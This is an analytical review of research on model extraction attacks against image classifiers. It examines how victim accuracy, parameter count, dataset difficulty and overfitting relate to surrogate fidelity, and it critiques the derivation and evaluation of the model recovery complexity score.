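Zhang, Li and colleagues propose another explanation, that the relationship depends on how well the victim was trained. Besides the 389 models, they attacked public models from security research, mostly from papers on adversarial examples. The CIFAR-10 models in this group form two clusters. The correlation between victim and surrogate accuracy was −0.362 in the more accurate cluster and +0.998 in the less accurate one.

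The correlation of +0.998 between victim and surrogate accuracy follows largely from arithmetic, so it is not strong evidence that victim accuracy predicts risk. Fidelity was high for many victims in the low cluster. If fidelity is 97%, the surrogate's accuracy can differ from the victim's by at most 3 points, so the two must rise and fall together. The correlation shows that surrogates inherited their victims' level of accuracy, but not that attackers copied the more accurate victims more faithfully.

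The positive result of Zhang, Hu and colleagues also doesn't depend entirely on poorly trained victims. Their LeViT models were only 81% to 84% accurate on CIFAR-10, while the other 12 victims were all above 90%. Unlike the low cluster of public models, the LeViT models had low fidelity (72% to 73%). Without them, the Pearson correlation falls from 0.95 to 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and stays at 0.88 on CIFAR-100. On STL-10, however, it falls from 0.90 to 0.45, so the strong correlation there depends heavily on the LeViT models.

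### Reversals within a family

An owner often chooses between versions of one design, and accuracy can rank those versions' vulnerability in the wrong order. Across the three ResNets on CIFAR-10 (ResNet20, ResNet32 and ResNet44), accuracy rises from 90.94% to 91.66% and 92.41%, while fidelity falls from 81.35% to 80.88% and 80.31%. The Pearson correlation between accuracy and fidelity is close to −1 for these ResNets, 0.73 for the six WideResNets, −0.13 for the three DenseNets and 0.74 for the four LeViT models. The overall correlation comes mostly from differences between families.

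Zhang, Hu and colleagues attribute the weaker and reversed correlations to the small gaps in accuracy within a family. The 1.04-point fall among the ResNets amounts to 104 of 10,000 test images, with one surrogate per victim, so on its own it could be chance. But small gaps should produce reversals at random, whereas their results across five datasets show a pattern. The table gives the change in victim accuracy, then the change in fidelity, when a network gets deeper (more layers) or wider (more units per layer).

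| Dataset | Deeper: ResNet20 to ResNet44 | Deeper: WideResNet22-2 to 40-2 | Wider: WideResNet22-2 to 22-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +1.47 / −1.04 | +0.49 / −2.78 | +1.65 / +2.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | +2.49 / −5.67 | +1.81 / −4.07 | +6.92 / +11.22 |
| STL-10 | +0.58 / −3.99 | +1.36 / −0.91 | +3.39 / +7.04 |
| FashionMNIST | +0.39 / −0.80 | +0.34 / −0.71 | +0.17 / +0.68 |
| CelebA | +0.40 / +0.96 | −0.95 / +0.53 | +0.90 / +6.74 |

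Widening the network raised both accuracy and fidelity on every dataset. Adding layers moved them in opposite directions in nine out of ten cases. Several of these changes are small, but the drops on CIFAR-100 are too large to attribute to the choice of test images.

The effect of depth could arise because deeper networks learn more slowly. The victims trained for 200 passes through the data and the surrogates for 100, so a deeper network may have had time to overtake a shallower one when trained as a victim but not when trained as a surrogate. On CIFAR-10, the gap between victim and surrogate accuracy grew from 10.7 points for ResNet20 to 12.4 for ResNet44. If this explanation is right, the deeper networks are no safer from an attacker who trains for longer.

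Victim accuracy is most useful for comparing victims from different model families on the same task, when their accuracies differ by several points and the attacker is likely to train a strong surrogate. Even then, the estimate is rough. A straight line predicting fidelity from accuracy for the 16 CIFAR-10 victims is off by about two points on average, while the three DenseNets differ from one another by less than 0.6 points.

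### Number of parameters

Across all 16 CIFAR-10 victims, parameter count correlates only weakly with fidelity (Pearson −0.28, Kendall 0.15), but the Kendall correlation rises to 0.73 when the four LeViT models are excluded. Those four are among the larger victims, with 8 to 38 million parameters, and have the lowest fidelity. Among the other 12, larger networks were usually easier to copy. Fidelity was 81.35% for the smallest, ResNet20 (272,474 parameters), and 89.69% for the largest, DenseNet201 (18.1 million parameters).

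This contradicts the intuition that a larger model is harder to copy, at least when the surrogate is equally large. A small surrogate may have more difficulty copying a large model, as the poor result against RegNetY-320 suggests, but that victim was also highly accurate, so size may not be the reason. Parameter count also can't distinguish between two victims of the same design. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, the ResNet-18 surrogate's fidelity differed by two points between the two ResNet-34s. The paper recommends considering the complexity of the classification task instead. Liu and colleagues found no clear effect of the victim's architectural complexity.

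### Dataset difficulty and number of classes

The task affects fidelity more than most differences between victims do. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that the ratio of average surrogate accuracy to average victim accuracy was 0.953 on SVHN, 0.796 on CIFAR-10 and 0.496 on ImageNet. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the other two have ten each, so the number of classes seems to matter, but it can't explain the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10.

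The dataset of 200 bird species is another exception. Its victims were about as accurate as the ImageNet victims, but their surrogates were much less accurate than the ImageNet surrogates, even though they had only a fifth as many classes to learn. Zhang, Li and colleagues point out that bird species are harder to tell apart than ImageNet's broader categories. The bird dataset also has only about 30 training images per class, while ImageNet has nearly 1,300, so the attacker had far fewer examples of each class.

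Averages over the 16 victims of Zhang, Hu and colleagues show the same problem with comparing accuracy across tasks:

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Victim accuracy | Surrogate accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 10 | 60,000 | 94.2% | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 90.9% | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| CelebA | 8 | 32,554 | 72.1% | 71.4% | 77.2% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 81.9% | 65.8% | 67.6% |
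| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 66.9% | 53.3% | 54.8% |

The STL-10 victims were almost ten points more accurate than the CelebA victims, but their surrogates were almost ten points less faithful. A likely reason is that the attacker's training set for STL-10 had only 5,000 images.

CelebA is also the only one of these datasets on which average fidelity exceeds the accuracy of both models. The classifiers sort faces by heavy make-up, a slightly open mouth and a smile, which are partly matters of judgement. The surrogate of the widest WideResNet had 73.72% accuracy and 83.24% fidelity, so it and the victim gave the same wrong answer on at least 9.5% of the test images. That is more than a third of the victim's mistakes, compared with at most a quarter for the CIFAR-10 surrogate discussed earlier. When a task's labels are ambiguous, a victim's mistakes can be systematic enough for a surrogate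 to learn, and low accuracy then limits fidelity less.

### Overfitting

A network overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data. Liu and colleagues measured this as training accuracy minus test accuracy, which an owner can calculate without an attack. They trained five designs on each of four datasets and copied every victim with a surrogate of the same design. The surrogate's fidelity to a ResNet18 victim was 92.7% on clothing images and 52.4% on STL-10, where the victim overfitted much more. They conclude that overfitted models are harder to steal because they memorise training data that an attacker usually doesn't have.

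All 20 victims had 100% training accuracy, so the overfitting score was 100% minus test accuracy. The finding is therefore equivalent to a positive correlation between victim accuracy and fidelity, as Zhang, Li and colleagues note in a footnote. The correlation comes largely from differences between datasets. The victims were 88% to 92% accurate on clothing images and 52% to 59% on STL-10. In one pair of STL-10 victims, the more overfitted one was easier to copy. It was a small network with 51.7% accuracy and a fidelity of 66.3%, while VGG19, a larger network, had 58.7% accuracy and a fidelity of 58.9%.

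The memorisation argument also fits poorly with the result that attackers did worse when they had the victim's own training images. If lacking those images were the main obstacle, having 70% of them should have helped.

A second experiment by Liu and colleagues gives better evidence for an effect of overfitting, because it compares victims trained for different lengths of time on the same dataset. On two face datasets, fidelity fell as training increased from 10 to 100 passes through the data, then levelled off. They don't report the victims' test accuracy at each stage, so it isn't clear how much of the fall was due to overfitting rather than changes in accuracy.

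They also trained victims with DP-SGD, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single example. On CelebA, the stronger of two settings reduced the small network's accuracy from 70.6% to 65.4% and raised fidelity from 80.3% to 90.3%, as one would expect if less memorisation made a model easier to copy. But on STL-10 and a second face dataset, accuracy and fidelity both fell, and on clothing images fidelity barely changed.

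Another candidate predictor is the success of membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.821 between its success and that of model extraction across their victims. An owner who has already tested for membership inference could use the result as a hint, but the correlation again mixes four datasets of different difficulty, and low membership risk may mean only that the task is easy.

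## Model recovery complexity

Zhang and colleagues propose model recovery complexity (MRC), a gradient-based score derived from a theory of very wide neural networks. It is meant to describe the function a victim has learned, which the victim's accuracy and parameter count do not. A low score should mean that the victim's answers are easy to learn and its extraction risk is therefore high.

The proof omits a square root, and the explanation of the score treats a length as a distance. A more modest interpretation holds despite both errors.

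### Treating a network as linear

Training changes a network's outputs by changing its weights. A small change in a weight changes the output by roughly that change times the gradient, which is the rate at which the output responds to that weight.

The toy network $f(x) = w^2x$ has one weight, $w$. At $w = 3$ and $x = 1$, its output is 9 and its gradient with respect to $w$ is 6. A linear approximation therefore gives an increase of 0.06 in the output when $w$ rises by 0.01, close to the true increase of 0.0601. When $w$ rises by 1, the approximation gives 6, but the true increase is 7. The approximation is good only for small changes in $w$.

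With many weights, the contributions add up. Let $\theta_0$ be the network's starting weights and $u$ the change that training makes to them. Then

$$f_{\theta_0+u}(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + g(x)^\top u,$$

where $g(x)$ is the list of gradients at the starting weights, one for each weight. The right-hand side is linear in $u$, though the output can still depend on the input $x$ in a complicated way. Width improves the approximation because each weight in a very wide network has to move only slightly to produce a given change in the output. In the limit of infinite width, the approximation becomes exact under suitable conditions.

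### The neural tangent kernel

If two inputs have similar gradients, any weight change that raises the output for one also raises it for the other. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures this similarity by multiplying the two lists of gradients entry by entry and adding the products:

$$k(x, x') = g(x)^\top g(x').$$

The matrix $\Theta$ contains this value for every pair of inputs. A classifier with $K$ classes has $K$ outputs per input, so for $N$ inputs $\Theta$ is an $NK \times NK$ matrix. For the CIFAR-10 training set, $NK$ is 500,000.

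A matrix of this kind stretches vectors in certain directions without rotating them, and its eigenvalues are the stretching factors. Each eigenvalue corresponds to a pattern of output changes, and the larger the eigenvalue, the smaller the weight change needed to produce that pattern. In an infinitely wide network, $\Theta$ stays constant during training. Its eigenvalues are also all positive if no input is a multiple of another, so $\Theta$ has an inverse.

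### Extraction as kernel regression

Suppose that the surrogate starts from the same weights as the victim did. Both then begin with the same outputs, and the attacker has to reproduce only the change that training made to the victim's outputs. Let $\Delta$ be the list of these changes on the query set, and let $h$ be the change in the surrogate's outputs. The attacker looks for the $h$ that minimises

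$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(h(x_i), \Delta_i\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert h\rVert^2.$$

The loss $\ell$ penalises differences from the victim. The norm $\lVert h\rVert$ is the length of the smallest weight change that produces $h$, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly the attacker prefers small changes. Fitting a function in this way is kernel regression.

The solution is a weighted sum of similarities to the queries, $h(x) = \sum_i k(x, x_i)\,\alpha_i$. Its values on the queries are $\Theta\alpha$, and its squared norm is $\alpha^\top\Theta\alpha$. If the surrogate matches the victim perfectly on the queries, then $\Theta\alpha = \Delta$, so $\alpha = \Theta^{-1}\Delta$ and

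$$\lVert h\rVert^2 = \Delta^\top\Theta^{-1}\Delta.$$

The right-hand side is MRC. Under the theory, it is the squared length of the smallest weight change that reproduces the victim's output changes.

A network with two weights and one output makes this concrete. Suppose that the gradients are (2, 0) for the first input and (0, 1) for the second, so that

$$\Theta = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

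| Output changes $\Delta$ | Smallest weight change | MRC |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 2²/4 + 1²/1 = 2 |
| (1, 2) | (0.5, 2) | 1²/4 + 2²/1 = 4.25 |

Both victims' outputs changed by the same overall amount, since 2² + 1² = 1² + 2². The second scores higher because its output changed more on the input to which the network responds less.

Here the two inputs have nothing in common. If they were similar, with

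$$\Theta = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

a victim that raised both outputs by 1 would score 1.05. One that raised the first by 1 and lowered the second by 1 would score 20, because it treats two similar inputs in opposite ways.

### Its origin in distillation

The formula comes from research on knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" network on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Extraction works similarly, but without the consent of the teacher's owner. *Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks* (Ji and Zhu, 2020) used $\Delta^\top\Theta^{-1}\Delta$ to analyse student networks.

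*Supervision Complexity and its Role in Knowledge Distillation* (Harutyunyan, Rawat and colleagues, 2023) studies the more general expression $Y^\top K^{-1}Y$, which it calls supervision complexity. Here $Y$ is the list of targets and $K$ is the student's kernel matrix. Supervision complexity is small when the targets follow patterns that the student can easily produce, or when the targets are numerically small. It is large for randomly assigned labels, and the paper's error bound based on it then stays close to a constant however many examples the student has.

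Their experiments suggest that the complexity of the targets affects learning. On CIFAR-100, a widened LeNet-5 student reached 50.1% accuracy when it learned from a fully trained teacher and 61.9% when it learned from a sequence of snapshots taken during the teacher's training, whose outputs gradually became more complex. This supports the general idea behind MRC, but the experiment measured accuracy and changed the sequence of targets, whereas an extraction attacker usually has only one finished model to learn from.

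Supervision complexity describes both the targets and the network that has to learn them. MRC can describe the victim alone only because, in the theory, the surrogate has the same kernel as the victim.

### The fidelity-gap bound

To connect the score to fidelity, Zhang and colleagues state an upper bound on the fidelity gap $G$, the share of inputs on which surrogate and victim disagree. It holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

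$$G \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{m_i \le \gamma\} + \frac{4K\,\Delta^\top\Theta^{-1}\Delta}{\gamma N}\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Theta)} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M_0/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The first term is the share of queries whose margin $m_i$ is at most a chosen threshold $\gamma$. The margin is the surrogate's score for the class the victim predicted, minus its highest score for any other class, so it is positive when the models agree. The term therefore counts narrow agreement as well as disagreement.

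The second term penalizes complexity and grows with MRC and the trace $\mathrm{Tr}(\Theta)$, which is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. A higher threshold $\gamma$ reduces this term but increases the first, so a good $\gamma$ has to balance the two.

The third term allows for an unlucky sample of queries and shrinks as $N$ grows. The quantity $M_0$ is $\gamma\sqrt{N}/(4K\sqrt{\kappa})$ rounded up, where $\kappa$ is the largest similarity any input has to itself. If $M_0$ is 100 and $\delta$ is 0.05, the third term is 0.03 for 50,000 queries and 0.31 for 400.

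Zhang and colleagues keep only $\Delta^\top\Theta^{-1}\Delta$ as their score because they consider that the whole bound takes too much computation, assumes an unrealistic attacker and depends on a careful choice of $\gamma$. They also object that the bound's first term depends on a particular attack. But if the surrogate fits perfectly, as they assume, its margins on the queries equal the victim's, so an owner could calculate that term without an attack.

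The bound is an upper limit on disagreement, so it could prove only that a victim is easy to copy. A high MRC raises the limit, but the actual disagreement can still be low. An owner therefore can't treat a high MRC as proof of protection, even if the theory is correct.

### How the practical score differs from the theory

The definition covers all of the victim's training inputs, which would be too slow to compute, so Zhang and colleagues use an approximation:

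1. From the training set, select the 200 inputs with the largest prediction margins and the 200 with the smallest. For CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, select 40 inputs in total.
2. Compute the trained victim's gradients on these inputs and build $\Theta$ from them.
3. Find the eigenvalues of $\Theta$, raise any that are below 0.5 to 0.5, and rebuild the matrix.
4. Subtract the class probabilities before training from those after training to get $\Delta$.
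5. Calculate $\Delta^\top\Theta^{-1}\Delta$.

Each of the first four steps departs from the theory, and each has a cost beyond the loss of precision.

#### Selecting extreme inputs

Zhang and colleagues based their choice of inputs on observations of two existing attacks, which generate their own queries. As the surrogates improved, the queries' average margin fell. They infer that attackers first learn a rough boundary from easy inputs, which have large margins, and then refine it with hard ones. They also cite earlier research that found both kinds useful for training.

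A falling average doesn't show that inputs with middling margins are unimportant. One of the two attacks is also weak evidence about what a successful attacker needs, because the surrogate's accuracy stayed below about 45%, while the victim's was 93.30%.

The selection also makes the score harder to interpret as a property of the whole function, because the score describes the victim's behaviour only on the clearest and least clear 0.8% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The paper defines the mixing ratio as the share of large-margin inputs but later describes it as the share of hard ones. The two definitions agree only at the default ratio of one half.

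#### Gradients after training

The theory computes the kernel $\Theta$ from gradients at the starting weights, but in real networks the kernel changes during training. A 2022 study by Mok and others found that it changes greatly early on and then settles. Zhang and colleagues cite this study and compute $\Theta$ at the end of training, once it has settled.

But the change in the victim's output depends on its weight change through the gradients along the whole training path, not just the final ones. In the toy network $f(x) = w^2x$, moving $w$ from 3 to 4 changes the output by 7 at $x = 1$. The starting gradient of 6 gives a score of 7²/6² = 1.36, and the final gradient of 8 gives 7²/8² = 0.77, while the true squared weight change is 1. When the gradients change during training, neither version of the score exactly measures the squared weight change used in the theory.

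Using training inputs is also a problem because a network's kernel aligns with its training labels as it trains, which makes those labels look simpler. Harutyunyan and colleagues observed this and measured complexity on 4,096 test inputs instead. A score from training inputs may therefore partly reflect how closely the victim fitted its training data, and the same function could score higher on fresh inputs.

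#### The floor under the eigenvalues

Dividing by a very small eigenvalue produces a huge and unstable number. The floor prevents this, but it also removes information about the patterns that are hardest to learn. In the example with two similar inputs, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1. Raising the second to 0.5 lowers the score from 20 to 4 for the victim that treats the inputs in opposite ways, while the simpler victim's score stays at 1.05.

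The full matrix has no inverse for some of these networks, so some repair is unavoidable. ResNet20 has 272,474 weights and the CIFAR-10 training set produces 500,000 outputs, so the gradients can't all be linearly independent. Harutyunyan and colleagues define supervision complexity as infinite in such cases, and by that convention MRC on the whole training set would be infinite for ResNet20. A sample of 400 inputs avoids this particular problem because it produces only 4,000 outputs.

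Zhang and colleagues chose a floor of 0.5 as a compromise. They report that 87.5% of the models had matrices with only positive eigenvalues at this floor, compared with 18.75% at 0.05 and 93.75% at 5. These percentages are odd, because any positive floor should make every eigenvalue positive. Rounding errors in rebuilding the matrix are a likely explanation. If so, some of the reported scores may depend on numerical noise.

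#### Probabilities in place of logits

The theory applies to logits, the raw outputs that a network converts into probabilities. Using the probabilities instead keeps the complexity score stable, because they stay between 0 and 1 while logits can grow very large during training.

The conversion to probabilities is not linear, however. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (2020) shows that a non-linear output layer prevents the kernel from staying constant, even in very wide networks. Using probabilities therefore violates the derivation's assumption that the kernel is constant.

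The published algorithm also doesn't specify whether the gradients are of the logits or the probabilities. If they are of the logits, $\Delta$ and $\Theta$ refer to different outputs, and the formula no longer gives the length of a weight change. If they are of the probabilities, which always sum to 1, at least one eigenvalue in ten is zero for a ten-class victim. That would help explain why so many matrices needed repair.

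### Whether the premises hold

#### Great width and a fixed kernel

None of the 16 victims is close to infinitely wide, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the matrices they computed do not behave as the theory predicts. Widening the layers would not always help because, according to *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, a single narrow layer in an otherwise wide network is generally enough to break the linear approximation.

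Training with cross-entropy loss, the usual way to train classifiers, causes another difficulty. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (Yu, Tian and Chen, 2025) studies two-class networks trained with this loss. On a correctly classified input with a hard label, the loss falls as the network becomes more confident but never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the outputs further apart.

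They prove that the weights grow without limit if the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix stays above some positive number. They then show that the kernel of a finite network, however wide, can't stay close to its infinite-width form if training continues indefinitely. With squared-error loss, by contrast, earlier work had proved that the kernel of a wide enough network stays close throughout training.

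The victims in *MER-Inspector* also trained with cross-entropy, but only for a few hundred epochs. Yu and colleagues' result concerns training that continues forever, and it covers fully connected networks with and without skip connections, not the convolutional and transformer designs that *MER-Inspector* tests. It therefore doesn't prove that the approximation fails for these victims, but it means that great width alone can't guarantee a fixed kernel for a classifier that trains long enough.

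#### Shared starting weights

If the surrogate starts from different weights, it has to learn the difference between the victim's final outputs and its own starting outputs, which is no longer $\Delta$. In the infinite-width limit, two random initializations of the same architecture would still have the same kernel. A surrogate with another architecture would also have a different kernel, so the same victim could be simple for one attacker and complex for another.

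In the distillation results, a ResNet-56 teacher with 72.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100 produced a ResNet-20 student with 68.2% accuracy and a widened LeNet-5 student with 50.1%. Most of the gap between the students reflects their own abilities, since they reached 67.7% and 47.3% without a teacher. Therefore, no number computed from the teacher alone could have predicted both results.

#### Zero error on the queries

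The proof assumes that the surrogate matches the victim exactly on the query set, which is stricter than necessary. Harutyunyan and colleagues show that the best solution can't have a larger norm than the perfectly fitting one, because it would then be worse on the norm and no better on the loss. This argument requires a loss that is zero for a perfect match. Cross-entropy with soft labels meets this condition after subtracting a constant that doesn't affect training.

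An imperfect fit still matters because the first term of the bound increases when the surrogate disagrees with the victim on the queries. Zhang and colleagues do not report this disagreement for their surrogates.

Hard labels are a more serious exception. A surrogate can match the finite logits that correspond to a soft label, but no finite logits produce the probability of 1 that a hard label assigns to its class. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore call the logit version of the formula ill-defined for hard labels. The derivation covers attackers who receive probabilities, so any success of the score against attackers who see only the top class is an experimental finding that doesn't follow from the theory.

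### The missing square root

The proof of the bound limits how complex the surrogate's function can be by limiting its norm. Zhang and colleagues correctly calculate that the squared norm of the perfectly fitting function is $\Delta^\top\Theta^{-1}\Delta$. In the next step, they use the same expression as a limit on the norm itself. The norm is the square root:

$$\lVert h\rVert = \sqrt{\Delta^\top\Theta^{-1}\Delta}.$$

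The mistake is harmless when the score is above 1, because the score is then larger than its square root, the norm, and the limit is only loose. In the earlier example, the score is 2 and the norm is 1.41. When the score is below 1, the limit is too low. If the victim's output changes were (0.2, 0.1) instead of (2, 1), the score would be 0.02 and the norm would be 0.14, about seven times the score.

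All the scores in *MER-Inspector* are below 1, with a maximum of 0.139. The paper's proof does not support its printed bound at these values. For ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, the score is 0.00353 and its square root is 0.0594, so the complexity term in the bound is about 17 times too small.

The mistake may come from the distillation paper. Harutyunyan and colleagues include the square root in their theorem for two classes, but their theorem for several classes has

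$$\Delta^\top\Theta^{-1}\Delta + 1$$

in its place, when written in the notation used here. The added 1 limits the damage, because it makes the printed expression at most about a fifth too small. Zhang and colleagues drop the 1 as well as the root.

The 1 appears because the proof first establishes the bound for whole-number limits on the norm and then rounds up. With the root and the 1 restored, the complexity term hardly depends on MRC for scores this low. ResNet20's score is 2.6 times that of the widest WideResNet on CIFAR-10 (0.00353 against 0.00135), but the corresponding factors in the corrected expression are 1.059 and 1.037, a difference of about 2%. A more refined proof could use steps smaller than whole numbers, but the existing one gives little theoretical reason to rank these two victims by MRC.

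Taking the square root doesn't change the order of the scores, so the mistake doesn't affect a ranking that uses MRC alone, but it matters to anyone citing the bound as a guarantee.

The scores are puzzlingly small. If a victim starts with ten nearly equal class probabilities and ends with almost all the probability on one class, the squared change is about 0.9 for one input, or roughly 300 for the whole sample after allowing for the uncertain inputs. A score of 0.00353 then implies a typical eigenvalue of about 85,000. Either almost all of the change follows patterns that the trained network produces very easily, or the calculation includes a scaling factor that the paper doesn't mention.

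### A length, not a distance

Zhang and colleagues also explain MRC intuitively. Let $u_v$ be the victim's weight change. An attacker with only some of the inputs can't recover all of $u_v$, because the attacker can't detect a weight change that doesn't affect the answers to those inputs. Under the linear theory, the attacker recovers the projection $Pu_v$, the part of the change that lies in the directions of the queries' gradients.

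They describe MRC as the distance between the projection and the full weight change. A small score would then mean that the attacker's weights end up close to the victim's. But their own formula gives

$$\Delta^\top\Theta^{-1}\Delta = u_v^\top P u_v = \lVert Pu_v\rVert^2,$$

which is the squared length of the projection. Ji and Zhu derived the same relationship and correctly described the square root as the length of the student's weight change.

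The two quantities are related by Pythagoras' theorem:

$$\lVert u_v\rVert^2 = \lVert Pu_v\rVert^2 + \lVert u_v - Pu_v\rVert^2.$$

For a given victim, the left-hand side is fixed, so a higher score means a smaller distance, which is the opposite of the published explanation.

Adding a third weight to the earlier example shows the difference. The two inputs now have gradients (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the third weight affects neither output. Compare two victims:

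| Victim's weight change | MRC with two inputs | Distance with two inputs | MRC with a third input | Distance with a third input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 3) | 2 | 3 | 11 | 0 |

With two inputs, the scores are equal but the distances differ. The third input has gradient (0, 0, 1) and reveals the change in the third weight. For the second victim, the distance falls to zero while the score rises from 2 to 11.

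#### What the reported scores show

More inputs reveal more of the weight change, so MRC should fall as the sample grows if it were a distance, but rise if it is a squared length. Zhang and colleagues report scores for 100, 200 and 400 inputs on four datasets, and for 20 and 40 inputs on CIFAR-100. Of the 144 increases in sample size, 139 raised the score, four lowered it and one left it unchanged.

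On CIFAR-10, quadrupling the number of inputs multiplied the score by 3.0 to 6.9 (median 3.95). The score therefore grew roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, with little sign of levelling off. By the logic of the linear theory, 400 inputs reveal only part of the victim's weight change.

All the exceptions are DenseNets. On CIFAR-100, doubling the sample from 20 to 40 inputs lowered the three DenseNet scores by factors of about 50 to 70, for example from 0.00453 to 0.00009. Under this selection rule, the larger sample should contain the smaller one, and the squared length then can't fall if the calculation is exact and the eigenvalues have no floor. The floor alone could at most halve the score. Numerical errors or an undocumented difference between the two calculations are more likely causes, so these scores deserve little trust.

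Ji and Zhu argue that how fast the student's weight change grows is more informative than how large it is. If the change soon levels off as the student gets more examples, the student has recovered most of what there is to learn, but if it keeps growing, the task is hard. They measure the percentage by which the length of the weight change grows for each 1% increase in examples. In their experiments with artificial data, this figure fell towards zero for smooth functions and stayed at about 0.8 when a coin flip decided each target's sign.

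For the median CIFAR-10 victim in *MER-Inspector*, the same calculation gives about 0.5. The comparison is rough because the larger samples add less extreme inputs rather than random ones, and the gradients are computed after training. Still, the growth rate is a natural alternative to MRC, and an owner could calculate it from smaller and larger parts of the same matrix.

#### Two conclusions that change

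Zhang and colleagues used the distance reading to explain why attackers benefit from choosing a mixture of easy and hard queries. They found that such a mixture gave lower scores than random inputs, which they interpreted as a smaller distance to the victim. The scores are lower for 11 of the 16 CIFAR-10 victims and higher for the other five. For those 11, the corrected reading suggests that the mixture reveals less of the victim's weight change than random inputs do, so the comparison does not support the explanation.

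The correction also shows that the theory conflicts with the attacker it describes. In a linear network, training moves the weights only along the gradients at the training inputs, so the victim's whole weight change lies in the span of those gradients. An attacker with all of those inputs, the same starting weights and a perfect fit therefore recovers the whole change, and fidelity is 1 for every victim.

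The worst-case attacker has those inputs and weights, yet measured fidelity on CIFAR-10 varied between victims and never reached 90%. The differences between victims must come from something the linear theory leaves out, such as changing kernels, different starting weights or unfinished training. MRC may still correlate with these differences, but the theory doesn't explain why it should.

Under the same premises, MRC on the whole training set equals the squared distance between the victim's starting and final weights. An owner who has kept both sets of weights can calculate this distance directly, without a kernel. Zhang and colleagues don't compare MRC with this simpler measure, so it is unclear how much the kernel adds.

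### What the score measures

MRC is best understood as a measure of how complex the learned function is on the selected inputs. It is low when changes in the victim's outputs follow patterns that the network produces easily, such as similar answers for similar inputs. It is high when the victim gives different outputs for inputs that are similar under its kernel. A function with high MRC would plausibly take more examples to copy, and the distillation research gives some support for this.

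The score also depends on the scale of the outputs, which has little to do with how hard the function is to copy. Halving every output change would reduce MRC to a quarter of its value. A less confident victim could therefore have a lower score even if its predicted classes stayed the same. In the bound, a smaller margin threshold $\gamma$ would offset this, but MRC doesn't include $\gamma$.

Gradients have a scale of their own. Suppose that a designer stores each weight as a number one tenth as large and multiplies it by ten inside the network. The network computes the same function, but its gradients are ten times larger, the entries of $\Theta$ are 100 times larger, and MRC is 100 times lower. Harutyunyan and colleagues avoid this by including the trace in what they call adjusted supervision complexity:

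$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\Delta^\top\Theta^{-1}\Delta\cdot\mathrm{Tr}(\Theta)}.$$

Multiplying every entry of $\Theta$ by 100 divides the first factor under the root by 100 and multiplies the second by 100, so the result stays the same. In the first two-input example, the adjusted value is 1.58 for the victim with an MRC of 2 and 2.30 for the one with 4.25, whatever the scale of the gradients. The corrected bound contains the same product, so dropping the trace also moves MRC further from the quantity the theory supports.

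The fixed floor of 0.5 adds to the problem, because it changes more of the eigenvalues in a network with small gradients than in one with large gradients. Gradient sizes are probably more similar within a network family than between families, so an owner has more reason to compare the scores of two ResNets than those of a ResNet and a LeViT.

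## How well the complexity score predicts measured risk

MRC can often tell which of two similar networks is easier to copy, and it is most accurate for ResNets and WideResNets. It fails badly when one of the two is a LeViT model. All the direct evidence comes from one experiment on 80 victim models, and weaknesses in that experiment leave it unclear how well the score would work on new ones.

### The comparison test

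Zhang and colleagues tested their comparator on the same 80 victims and measured each victim's risk as the fidelity of one surrogate. The 16 architectures are three ResNets, six WideResNets, three DenseNets and four LeViT models. The first three families are convolutional networks, while LeViT is based on the transformer.

The 16 victims on one dataset form 120 pairs, so the five datasets give 600. Zhang and colleagues entered each pair in both orders, which makes 1,200 examples. Of these, 270 compare victims from the same family and 930 from different families.

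Their comparator is a small network that predicts which of two victims is riskier. It has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units and takes six inputs: the accuracy and MRC of both victims, and the difference in each measure. They trained it on 80% of the examples and tested it on the other 20%, then did the same with accuracy alone and with MRC alone. The table gives the comparison accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

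| Pairs | Test examples | Accuracy alone | MRC alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 54 | 53.70% | 88.89% | 79.63% |
| Different families | 186 | 89.78% | 55.38% | 93.01% |
| All | 240 | 85.00% | 70.42% | 89.58% |

The main argument for combining accuracy and MRC is that they succeed on different pairs. Accuracy is almost useless for pairs within a family, as is MRC for pairs from different families. Over all pairs, adding MRC to accuracy raised the number of correct answers from 204 to 215 out of 240.

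Within families, however, adding accuracy to MRC lowered the number of correct answers from 48 to 43 out of 54. With only 216 training examples, the comparator may have learned chance patterns in the accuracies. The difference in scale between the inputs may also have contributed. The highest MRC in the experiment is 0.139 and most are below 0.03, so differences in accuracy are usually much larger than differences in MRC, and Zhang and colleagues do not mention rescaling either input.

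Leaving the two differences out of the inputs lowered the combined result from 89.58% to 86.25%, even though a network can calculate them from the other four inputs. This is another sign that the comparator had trouble learning simple relationships.

### Two rules that need no training

Zhang and colleagues publish the accuracy, MRC and fidelity of all 80 victims, so anyone can check how well accuracy and MRC predict risk without a comparator. One rule predicts that the more accurate victim in a pair is riskier, and the other predicts that the victim with the lower MRC is. The table shows the results of both rules on all 600 pairs, using the default sample sizes for MRC.

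| Pairs | Number | Right by accuracy | Right by MRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNets | 15 | 3 | 14 |
| Two WideResNets | 75 | 50 | 70 |
| Two DenseNets | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Two LeViT models | 30 | 16 | 20 |
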